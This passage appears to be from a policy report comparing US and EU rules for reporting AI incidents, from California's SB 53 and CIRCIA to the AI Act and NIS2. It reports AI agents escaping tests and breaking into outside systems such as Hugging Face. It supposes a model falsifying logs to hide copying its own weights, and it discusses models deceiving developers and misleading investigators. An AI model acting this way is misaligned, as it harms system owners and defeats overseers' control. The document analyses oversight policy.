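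This worry is stronger because the hacking law may not cover these cases. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. OpenAI intended its agents to attack a test network, and there is no sign that anyone there intended them to enter Hugging Face. An agent cannot be charged, and courts have yet to decide whether its apparent aims could count as its operator's intent. Victims who sue under the Act must also show intentional access, and Congress expressly ruled out claims for negligent software design. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports experts' doubts that US law covers rogue agents at all, at a time when the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe.

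Victims would have to rely mostly on state law, including negligence claims. A plaintiff has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage, and many states restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. If federal agencies don't act, Congress passes no new duties and a safe harbour also blocks state claims, a victim could have no legal recourse.

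Because of the intent requirement, a developer's first accidental break-in is probably not a crime. If the developer learns that its agents tend to escape and reruns the same test unchanged, a prosecutor has a better argument, though still a difficult one. Internal reports about earlier escapes are the natural evidence of what the developer knew, so a badly advised company might conclude that it is safer not to investigate. A safe harbour that required a proper investigation would at least give companies a reason to do one.

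Some proposed bills would limit developers' liability, while others would expand it. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have acted intentionally or recklessly and must have published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer could meet the publication condition without ever reporting an incident, so the bill would greatly reduce liability in exchange for little information about failures. Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause, without requiring victims to prove a defect. In October a House Democrat also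 published a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Strict liability gives developers less reason than negligence law does to hide their mistakes. Under negligence law, an honest account of what engineers knew may let a plaintiff prove fault when they otherwise could not. Under strict liability, the developer pays regardless of fault, so explaining the fault adds little to what it owes. It would still have a strong reason to hide that the incident happened, or that its model was the cause. The model bill is also limited to catastrophes, and none of the known incidents of 2026 came close to being one.

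A narrower protection would avoid much of the conflict by covering the report but not the conduct it describes. CIRCIA already does this for mandatory reports to CISA. A plaintiff cannot use the report as evidence, but can prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses. A similar rule for AI would have let OpenAI send the government a frank early account while leaving California free to sue. It wouldn't satisfy a company that mainly fears being sued. It also works poorly for public reports, since a court can hardly disregard what is already widely known.

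Regulators could add their own promise not to penalise a company that reports within a few days of discovery, tells the victim and keeps the evidence, unless it acted recklessly. OpenAI would not have qualified, because it was slow to give notice of the Medicare break-in. The promise would also have to last, because a victim may sue or an agency may open a case years after a report. A developer that reports under a 12-month policy needs to know that future officials will honour it.

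## Reporting duties in the United States

Legal protection matters most when a company can choose whether to report an incident, and some US laws remove that choice. California already requires AI developers to report the most serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. A federal law will also require reports of serious cyberattacks once its final rule takes effect. However, none of these four laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

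### Three states, one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

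Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

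A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

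SB 53 usually requires someone to be hurt before an incident must be reported, whereas the federal tests for cybersecurity and control incidents don't require actual harm. Deception of the developer is the only SB 53 trigger that requires no injury or damage, and the developer makes the first judgement on whether the deception shows an increased catastrophic risk.

A developer must report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short and includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, so it can file before the investigation is finished.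 The public cannot obtain the report through a records request.

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final form on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, but gives developers 72 hours to report one instead of California's 15 days. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department has required banks to report cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2017, so it probably has more experience with such notices than an emergency agency does.

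*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) lists the other differences between the two laws. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at universities. The state can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeated violation. Large developers must also register and help pay for the office that supervises them.

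Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Reports will go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The deadline is again 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

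The starting point of a deadline can matter as much as its length. Suppose engineers notice on 1 March 2027 that a model has falsified its logs, apparently to hide that it was copying its weights to an outside server, but need two weeks to be sure. New York's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, or when it makes a formal determination. If the falsified logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the report is due on 4 March. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident. It might say that it did so only on 15 March, when the engineers were certain, and report on 30 March.

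None of the three laws requires developers to notify the victim. If a company's agent entered someone else's system, the company could meet every reporting deadline without the system's owner learning of the intrusion, unless the state told the owner.

### The federal rule for cyberattacks

Congress passed CIRCIA, the law on cyber incident reporting by critical infrastructure companies, in March 2022, but companies do not have to follow it until CISA finishes the detailed rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and a target of May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal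 civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

Once the rule is in force, an organisation will have 72 hours to report a serious incident after it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The draft covers any organisation in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is larger than a small business. It also covers certain kinds of organisation whatever their size, including hospitals, communications providers and some defence contractors. Poireault quotes an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would be covered in total.

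The draft would probably cover the big AI developers. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and these companies are far too large to count as small businesses. Some also work for the military. But many commenters asked CISA to narrow the draft's scope, so the final text could exclude them.

Under CIRCIA, the organisation that suffers an incident must report it, so a covered developer would not have to report everything its agents did. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital, the hospital has 72 hours to tell CISA. The developer has to report only if its own systems also suffered a serious incident. This rule rests on the assumption that the company with the information is the injured party.

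CIRCIA has stronger enforcement than the state AI laws in some respects. CISA will be able to issue subpoenas, and the government can take a company to court or exclude it from federal contracts. The draft also requires organisations to keep logs and other evidence for two years. Anthropic was able to find its January break-in months later because it had kept the transcripts, so a similar retention rule for agents would be useful even without a stricter duty to report.

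Other federal rules cover parts of the problem. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. Healthcare and financial companies have extra duties when personal data leaks, and all 50 states have their own data-breach laws. An agent that enters a database of pump prices and takes no personal data would probably trigger none of these requirements. A bill in Congress would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, but has not become law.

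| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | CIRCIA (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with models linked to New York | Frontier developers | Larger organisations in 16 sectors, and some smaller ones |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious cyber incident, or a ransom payment |
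| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same | The same | 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | CISA |
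| Status | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Final rule under review |

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's wording makes that conclusion easy to understand.

| Test | Applied to the breach |
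|---|---|
| Access to model weights that causes death or injury | Not met, since nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Not met. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the damage came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Not met. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but without injury |
| Deception of the developer | Doubtful |
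| CIRCIA, had it been in force | Hugging Face would report if it was large enough; OpenAI only for damage to its own systems |

Only the deception test is open to much dispute. The law's exception for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI had designed this one to provoke hacking, not to see whether the agents would deceive OpenAI. The breach also arguably demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk, because unsupervised agents attacked a real company. But breaking out through a technical flaw is not the same as deceiving the people in charge. The state would have needed evidence that the agents had actively misled OpenAI, which held most of the evidence.

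New York and Illinois use the same definition in their laws, so the result would be the same there. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. The shorter deadlines would therefore have made no difference in 2026. Even if the breach had qualified in California, a report would not have been due until about 5 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

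CIRCIA would have done a little better, because it does not require an incident to have caused injuries. CISA might have received a report from Hugging Face in mid-July, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI might separately have had to report the damage to its own research systems. An analyst with both reports could have connected them. The questions on CISA's revised form would not have helped much, though. According to Mascellino, the incident types it lists include malware, manipulation of people, hacking and insiders. OpenAI could reasonably have ticked hacking or insiders, but neither would have shown an analyst that the intruder was an AI agent acting without instructions. CISA has not said whether it will use this form under CIRCIA.

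SB 53's high threshold was a political choice. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, after eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. The Hugging Face breach would have been much more likely to qualify under that bill, because an increase in risk would have been enough. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original.

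OpenAI has also changed its position on SB 53, which it had opposed. In August it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company had already suffered the bad publicity, and a stricter law would apply to its competitors too.

On 18 November, California published recommendations to expand incident reporting and require developers to have tested ways of shutting a model down. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also lists proposals to let the state order a shutdown in an emergency, set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

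A simple change to the threshold would be to require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outsider's system. This would cover the Hugging Face, Medicare, Gemini and Claude break-ins without asking developers to predict a catastrophe. It would exclude the visa applications, the police tip and near-misses, so it probably wouldn't overwhelm officials with reports. It would also produce more useful evidence than the current test, because the state would receive reports of early warnings instead of waiting for deaths and learning about the warnings from the news.

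### What the federal task force can demand

The Super Intelligence Force uses much broader language than the states. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, its leaders told AI companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence. Stan reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

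The demand for immediate disclosure came before companies had a way to comply. The warning did not specify which events it covered, how many hours counted as "delayed" or which office should receive reports. The task force assigned Michael to build the reporting system, which is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It could therefore include many events that fall far below the states' threshold. These categories mix attacks on an AI system with harm that the system causes. If Michael's form does not separate the two, it will have the same gap as CISA's checklist.

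A defence official can protect classified information and reach military cyber specialists quickly, but may also be an awkward recipient. A developer whose agent has broken into a foreign company might hesitate to give details of a working attack to a department that conducts cyber operations. The foreign company would have even more reason to worry about that department having them.

At the task force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers. EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, says the standards would cover both reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. One standard for both could give companies a single set of contacts and forms. It would still need to distinguish reporting from sharing, so that sharing a warning does not accidentally trigger a reporting duty, a concern the Frontier Model Forum raised in May. The members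 discussed possible approaches but adopted no rule.

None of this is legally binding, and a task force cannot create a duty to report by announcing one. Participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account that Stan cites, and the accord that companies signed in September relies on their goodwill.

A developer may well obey an informal demand from the federal government, because ignoring it could be risky. In June the government used export controls to make Anthropic take Fable offline within hours, although no law required a licence to release a model. It also buys AI services and could stop buying them. However, outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to every company, whereas a court can examine how California applies a written threshold.

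The states have allowed for a federal standard. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal version, but breaking it violates California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable against developers that choose to follow it. New York has a similar provision. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), in its May text, also requires the federal document to mandate independent audits. If Michael's standards contain no audits, a developer might satisfy California and New York with one federal report and still have to file another in Illinois.

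### How California carries out its law

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, examines the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. It starts from a dilemma about evidence. If governments write detailed rules now, the technology may soon make them useless, but if they wait until the risks are well understood, people may be hurt. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by having developers design their own safety practices and disclose how they work, while the state checks their claims.

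*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative research institute AEI, takes a similar view, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The approach makes sense for safety testing, where developers know far more than officials do. It works less well for incidents under the current threshold. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Agents repeatedly broke into other people's computers in the year the first summary will cover, but the summary will contain very little about that year if no event qualified.

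The Carnegie study says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and lists how to sort that information among the early decisions that will shape the law for years. The office must review every report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review those from the public, which include reports from victims. This discretion is sensible if most public reports turn out to be complaints about chatbots, but if Hugging Face had reported an unknown AI intruder in July, the office would not have had to review its report. The office could fix this without new legislation by always reviewing reports from organisations that describe unauthorised access to their systems.

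SB 53 also gives governments ways to learn about risks besides incident reports. Large developers must send the office regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal use only, so a summary might cover the danger from such a model even when no incident report is due. Staff who manage these risks can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company poses a catastrophic danger or has broken the law, and the company may not retaliate. New York's law has no such protection.

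The most promising route may be the safety framework that each large developer must publish. The framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine a company that does not follow its own framework. A developer could include a promise to notify the victim of any break-in within three days. Making the promise would be voluntary, but breaking it could then bring a fine of up to $1 million. Because a cautious company will promise as little as possible, Singer and colleagues treat the required level of detail as an important choice.

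Some of the study's writers have since moved to organisations that the law affects. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic. These moves do not make their analysis wrong, and the call for more information on serious incidents hardly favours developers.

### Open models and other people's agents

The state laws impose duties on whoever trained a very large model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this approach misses much of the danger from agents. It cites a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. The worm changed its strategy as it spread.

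Suppose a criminal released such a worm. If its model had needed less than 10²⁶ operations to train, it would have no frontier developer, and nobody would have to report under the state laws. If the model was larger, its developer would be covered but might know nothing about the attack, because people who download a model's weights can run it without the developer seeing what they do. CIRCIA handles this case better, because a hospital that the worm infected would have to report the infection regardless of which model was behind it or how much computing power its training took.

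Deployed agents cause a similar problem. A business might build a purchasing agent on another company's model, give it a credit card and connect it to suppliers' websites. If the agent broke into a supplier's systems, the business would hold the instructions and payment records, the developer might hold the transcript, and only the developer would have any duty under the state laws. The laws also don't cover evaluation firms unless they train frontier models themselves. One such firm, Irregular, knew about the Gemini break-ins before Google did, and another, Trajectory Labs, ran the test that led agents to Epoch AI's website.

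Illinois has tried to deal with modified models. Under the May text, when an unrelated person creates a new version of a model, the original developer is not responsible for it as a developer, but that person may be if the new version meets the definition of a frontier model. The definition includes the computing power used in the original training, so it is unclear whether a small company that cheaply fine-tunes a huge open model becomes a frontier developer. If it does, a start-up could take on reporting duties without realising it. If it does not, a modified model may have no responsible developer.

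Matias and Zhang propose judging risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting it works in, and collecting reports from everyone in the supply chain. This would cover the purchasing agent and the evaluation firms. It would also require reports from thousands of small businesses, many of which could not tell a control incident from an ordinary software fault. California's legislators wanted to avoid that burden, although they acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day need further laws. A reasonable compromise would be to require any business to report when its agent breaks into someone else's system, and leave the analysis to the developer.

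Matias and Zhang also warn that training a model through rewards can teach it to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. A report that relies on the model's own explanation of why it acted may therefore be wrong, so officials should ask for the logs as well.

### One incident, many forms

CIRCIA was partly meant to simplify federal cyber reporting, which involves 22 agencies and 13 forms. It set up a Cyber Incident Reporting Council under the Department of Homeland Security to harmonise overlapping duties. It also exempts an organisation from reporting to CISA if the organisation already gives another federal agency much the same information in a similar time, provided the two agencies have agreed to share it. This exemption matters a great deal to the 72,000 defence contractors covered by the draft rule, which already report cyber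 incidents to the Pentagon. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The White House has not yet released the text, so companies cannot tell how well the rule fits those requirements.

AI reporting could soon need the same treatment. In the example of the model that falsified its logs, the developer would have to notify New York's financial regulator and two Illinois offices by 4 March, and California by the middle or end of the month. If CIRCIA's rule were in force and the loss of the weights were serious enough, the developer would also have to tell CISA by 4 March. Michael's office would presumably want to hear immediately. Reporting to the states would not excuse the developer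 from reporting to CISA, since the exception covers only reports to other federal agencies.

Reporting to all three states should take only modest extra work, because they request nearly the same few facts about the same kind of incident. One document could serve all three, and in practice developers would have to finish it by the shortest deadline. Adding the federal reports would be harder, since CISA asks for technical details about an attack and the states ask why an event counts as a critical safety incident.

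Harmonising rules too early also has a drawback. New York and Illinois made compliance easier by copying California's definition, but that definition included a threshold that none of the 2026 break-ins had met. If California now lowers its threshold alone, companies will face rules that differ between states. If it waits for the other two states or the federal government to act, all three will keep consistent rules that are rarely used. Different thresholds for a year or so would do less harm, because a developer can always satisfy both a stricter state and a looser one with the same report.

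## Reporting duties in the European Union

The European Union has a law that requires AI developers to report serious incidents, whether or not dozens of people have died. Congress has not passed one. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Four other EU laws, on cybersecurity and personal data, can apply to the same incident, and each sets its own deadlines and specifies who must receive the report. Even so, lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach.

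### Serious incidents under Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must track and document serious incidents, and report the relevant information and possible remedies "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

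Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One patient becoming seriously ill is enough for a serious incident, and the harm can be indirect, such as when a doctor follows a model's wrong advice about a dose. The third item requires no physical harm. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, so an agent that copied medical records might cause a serious incident.

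The definition of a serious incident does not list security breaches. If thieves have copied a model's weights but not yet used them, it is hard to say which of the four harms has occurred. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding.

The definition also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, while Article 55 regulates the models inside them. Thousands of businesses may build products on one model, and the model's developer may never hear about an accident involving one of those products.

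### The deadlines in the code of practice

The Act sets no number of days for these reports. The numbers come from the voluntary code of practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the deadlines for a first report:

| Kind of incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Within 5 days |
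| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Within 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the deadline for reporting stolen model weights. This makes sense if the purpose is to prevent further harm, since a thief can start using stolen weights at once, and whoever disrupted one power company may be about to disrupt another.

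Each reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, so, as in the United States, a developer that doesn't look for incidents gets more time to report them than one that does.

The first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its role, and what the company has done or thinks the authorities should do. The company notes anything it doesn't yet know. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final version within 60 days after that.

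The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. CISA's checklist for AI incidents has no heading for this. The code also calls for related patterns, such as data on near-misses, which makes it one of the few official schemes to collect such data. But the report includes a near-miss only if a serious incident has followed.

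A company that has not signed the code must still report without undue delay, and would have to justify its timing if the Commission asked. OpenAI is a full signatory, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### High-risk systems and the 2026 postponement

Article 73 creates a separate duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The definition of a serious incident is the same, but providers report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries.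 The first report may be incomplete.

The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Security teams, by contrast, often want to patch the software or return to an earlier version within the hour. To fix the system that quickly and still preserve the evidence, the team needs to save an exact copy of the faulty system first.

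The Commission published draft guidance on this article on 26 September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). The guidance came with a long reporting template, so Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* advised companies to keep their documentation up to date because they would not have time to assemble it after an incident.

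An amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, nobody has to file an Article 73 report. If hiring software built on a general-purpose model unlawfully rejects thousands of people in 2027, only the model's developer will have to report it under the AI Act, and the developer may learn of it later than everyone else involved.

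### Four laws on cybersecurity and data

The other laws were written for networks, products, banks and personal data. Whether a company must report under them depends on its role in the incident, and little on whether the system involved counts as AI.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud services | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | National incident response team or cyber authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification |
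| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | A flaw in the product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or a month after the notification for an incident |
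| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major incident in their computer systems | Financial supervisor | First notice 4 hours after classifying the incident as major and normally within 24 hours of learning of it, second report 72 hours after the first, final report a month after the second |
| GDPR | The organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible; the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high |

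NIS2 is a directive, so companies follow the national laws that put it into effect. Governments had until October 2024 to pass these laws, and many were late. The directive does not list AI training as a sector, but a developer that sells access to its models over the internet may count as a cloud provider. If so, the Commission's detailed rules for cloud services cover stolen weights more clearly than the AI Act does. Under those rules, an incident is significant if it can lead to the theft of the company's trade secrets, and weights that a developer keeps secret are a very clear example.

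The company must state in the early warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. This raises the same problem as CISA's checklist when the intruder is an AI agent acting without instructions.

The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, 15 months before most of the rest of the Act. They cover phone apps and other software that people install, and any online service the software needs to work, but not a service that exists only as a website. The maker of the flawed product has to report, so if a gang broke into an AI developer's network through another flaw like Citrix Bleed, Citrix would have to file the report.

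A flaw counts as exploited under this Act only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. It is unclear whether an AI agent acting on its own is a malicious actor. If such an agent breaks into a product, the product's maker would do better to report the flaw anyway, because a criminal's agent can find it too. The reporting duty does not cover flaws that AI models discover but nobody has yet exploited.

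DORA applies to banks that buy from AI developers, but not to AI developers as such. Banks follow it instead of NIS2's reporting rules. An incident is usually major if it affects a critical service and either involves a hostile intrusion that could lead to data loss or passes two other thresholds, such as the number of customers affected and the cost. A bank can classify an incident at its supplier only after the supplier tells it what happened.

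Under GDPR, a developer often has two roles at once. It decides how to use its own customers' account details, so it must notify the data protection authority if they leak. When it stores client conversations on behalf of a bank and those leak, the bank must notify the authority, and the developer must tell the bank without undue delay.

### One theft and its calendar

Suppose an AI developer with its European headquarters in Belgium finds at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027 that intruders have copied the weights of its best model. The intruders also took its customers' account details and a German bank's stored conversations with clients, and had access to the server that sends updates to the developer's phone app. The developer has signed the code of practice and counts as a cloud provider under NIS2. It tells the bank at noon, and the bank classifies the incident as major at 3 p.m.

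| Latest time | Who reports | To whom | Under which rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February, without undue delay | Developer | The bank | GDPR |
| Monday, 7 p.m. | Bank | Financial supervisor, first notice | DORA |
| Tuesday 2 February, 9 a.m. | Developer | National response team, early warning | NIS2 |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Developer | National response team and ENISA, early warning | Cyber Resilience Act |
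| Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | Developer | National response team, notification | NIS2 |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Developer | National response team and ENISA, notification | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Developer | Data protection authority | GDPR |
| Thursday, noon | Bank | Data protection authority | GDPR |
| Thursday, 7 p.m. | Bank | Financial supervisor, second report | DORA |
| Saturday 6 February | Developer | AI Office, first report | Code of practice |
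| Thursday 4 March | Developer | National response team, final report | NIS2 |
| Thursday 4 March | Developer | National response team and ENISA, final report | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Thursday 4 March | Bank | Financial supervisor, final report | DORA |
| Saturday 6 March | Developer | AI Office, update if the incident is unresolved | Code of practice |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | Developer | AI Office, final report | Code of practice |

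The table counts hours and days without adjustment and assumes that each company files at the last moment. The EU's general rules on time limits may allow slightly longer, particularly when a deadline falls on a weekend, but they may not apply to the code of practice, which isn't legislation, so the developer would be wise to treat Saturday as the limit. The bank is also responsible for telling clients, without undue delay, if their conversations could be used to defraud them.

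The two companies owe authorities nine reports in the first six days, and the developer owes six of them. Belgium's response team receives reports of the same theft by two routes, because it is both an incident at a cloud provider and a danger to an app. Most of the early reports contain the same facts, so the main burden is probably on the lawyers, who have to decide which laws apply while the engineers are still finding out what was stolen.

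The AI Office is notified last, though it is the only recipient whose main concern is what the stolen model can do. If the model could help someone carry out cyberattacks, five days is a long time for the AI Office to be unaware of the theft. The response team could tell the AI Office sooner, but the early warning it receives has no field for the model's capabilities.

Article 73 adds nothing to this calendar, because it will not yet apply in February 2027 and because theft alone does not make a general-purpose model a high-risk system.

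If the model had copied out its own weights, the developer's reporting deadlines would be much the same, because the code's five-day limit also covers that case. If the developer's agent instead breaks into a hospital, the hospital has the reporting duties under NIS2 and GDPR, much as it would under CIRCIA in the United States. Only the AI Act requires the developer to report.

### A single reporting point

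In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies submit incident reports through one portal run by ENISA, which would pass each report to the right authorities. The portal would build on the platform for the Cyber Resilience Act and also take reports under NIS2, DORA, GDPR and two other laws. The same proposal would relax GDPR by giving companies 96 hours to notify the authority of a breach and requiring them to do so only if the breach is likely to pose a high risk to people.

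In the example, the developer could describe the theft once on Tuesday and add to the same file on Thursday. Each law would keep its own trigger for reporting, so lawyers would still have to work out which ones apply. The proposal also leaves out the AI Act, so the AI Office would still receive a separate report. That omission is hard to justify for stolen weights, because the facts would be the same in each report. It makes more sense for a break-in by an AI agent, which would fit badly into a form designed for network intrusions.

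The portal is still only a proposal, in a different bill from the one that postponed the high-risk duties. The bill would give ENISA 18 months after it takes effect to get the portal working. Even if the EU had adopted the bill on the day the Commission proposed it, companies could not have counted on the portal before May 2027. For now, they file every report in the calendar separately.

### OpenAI's notice and the Commission's inquiry

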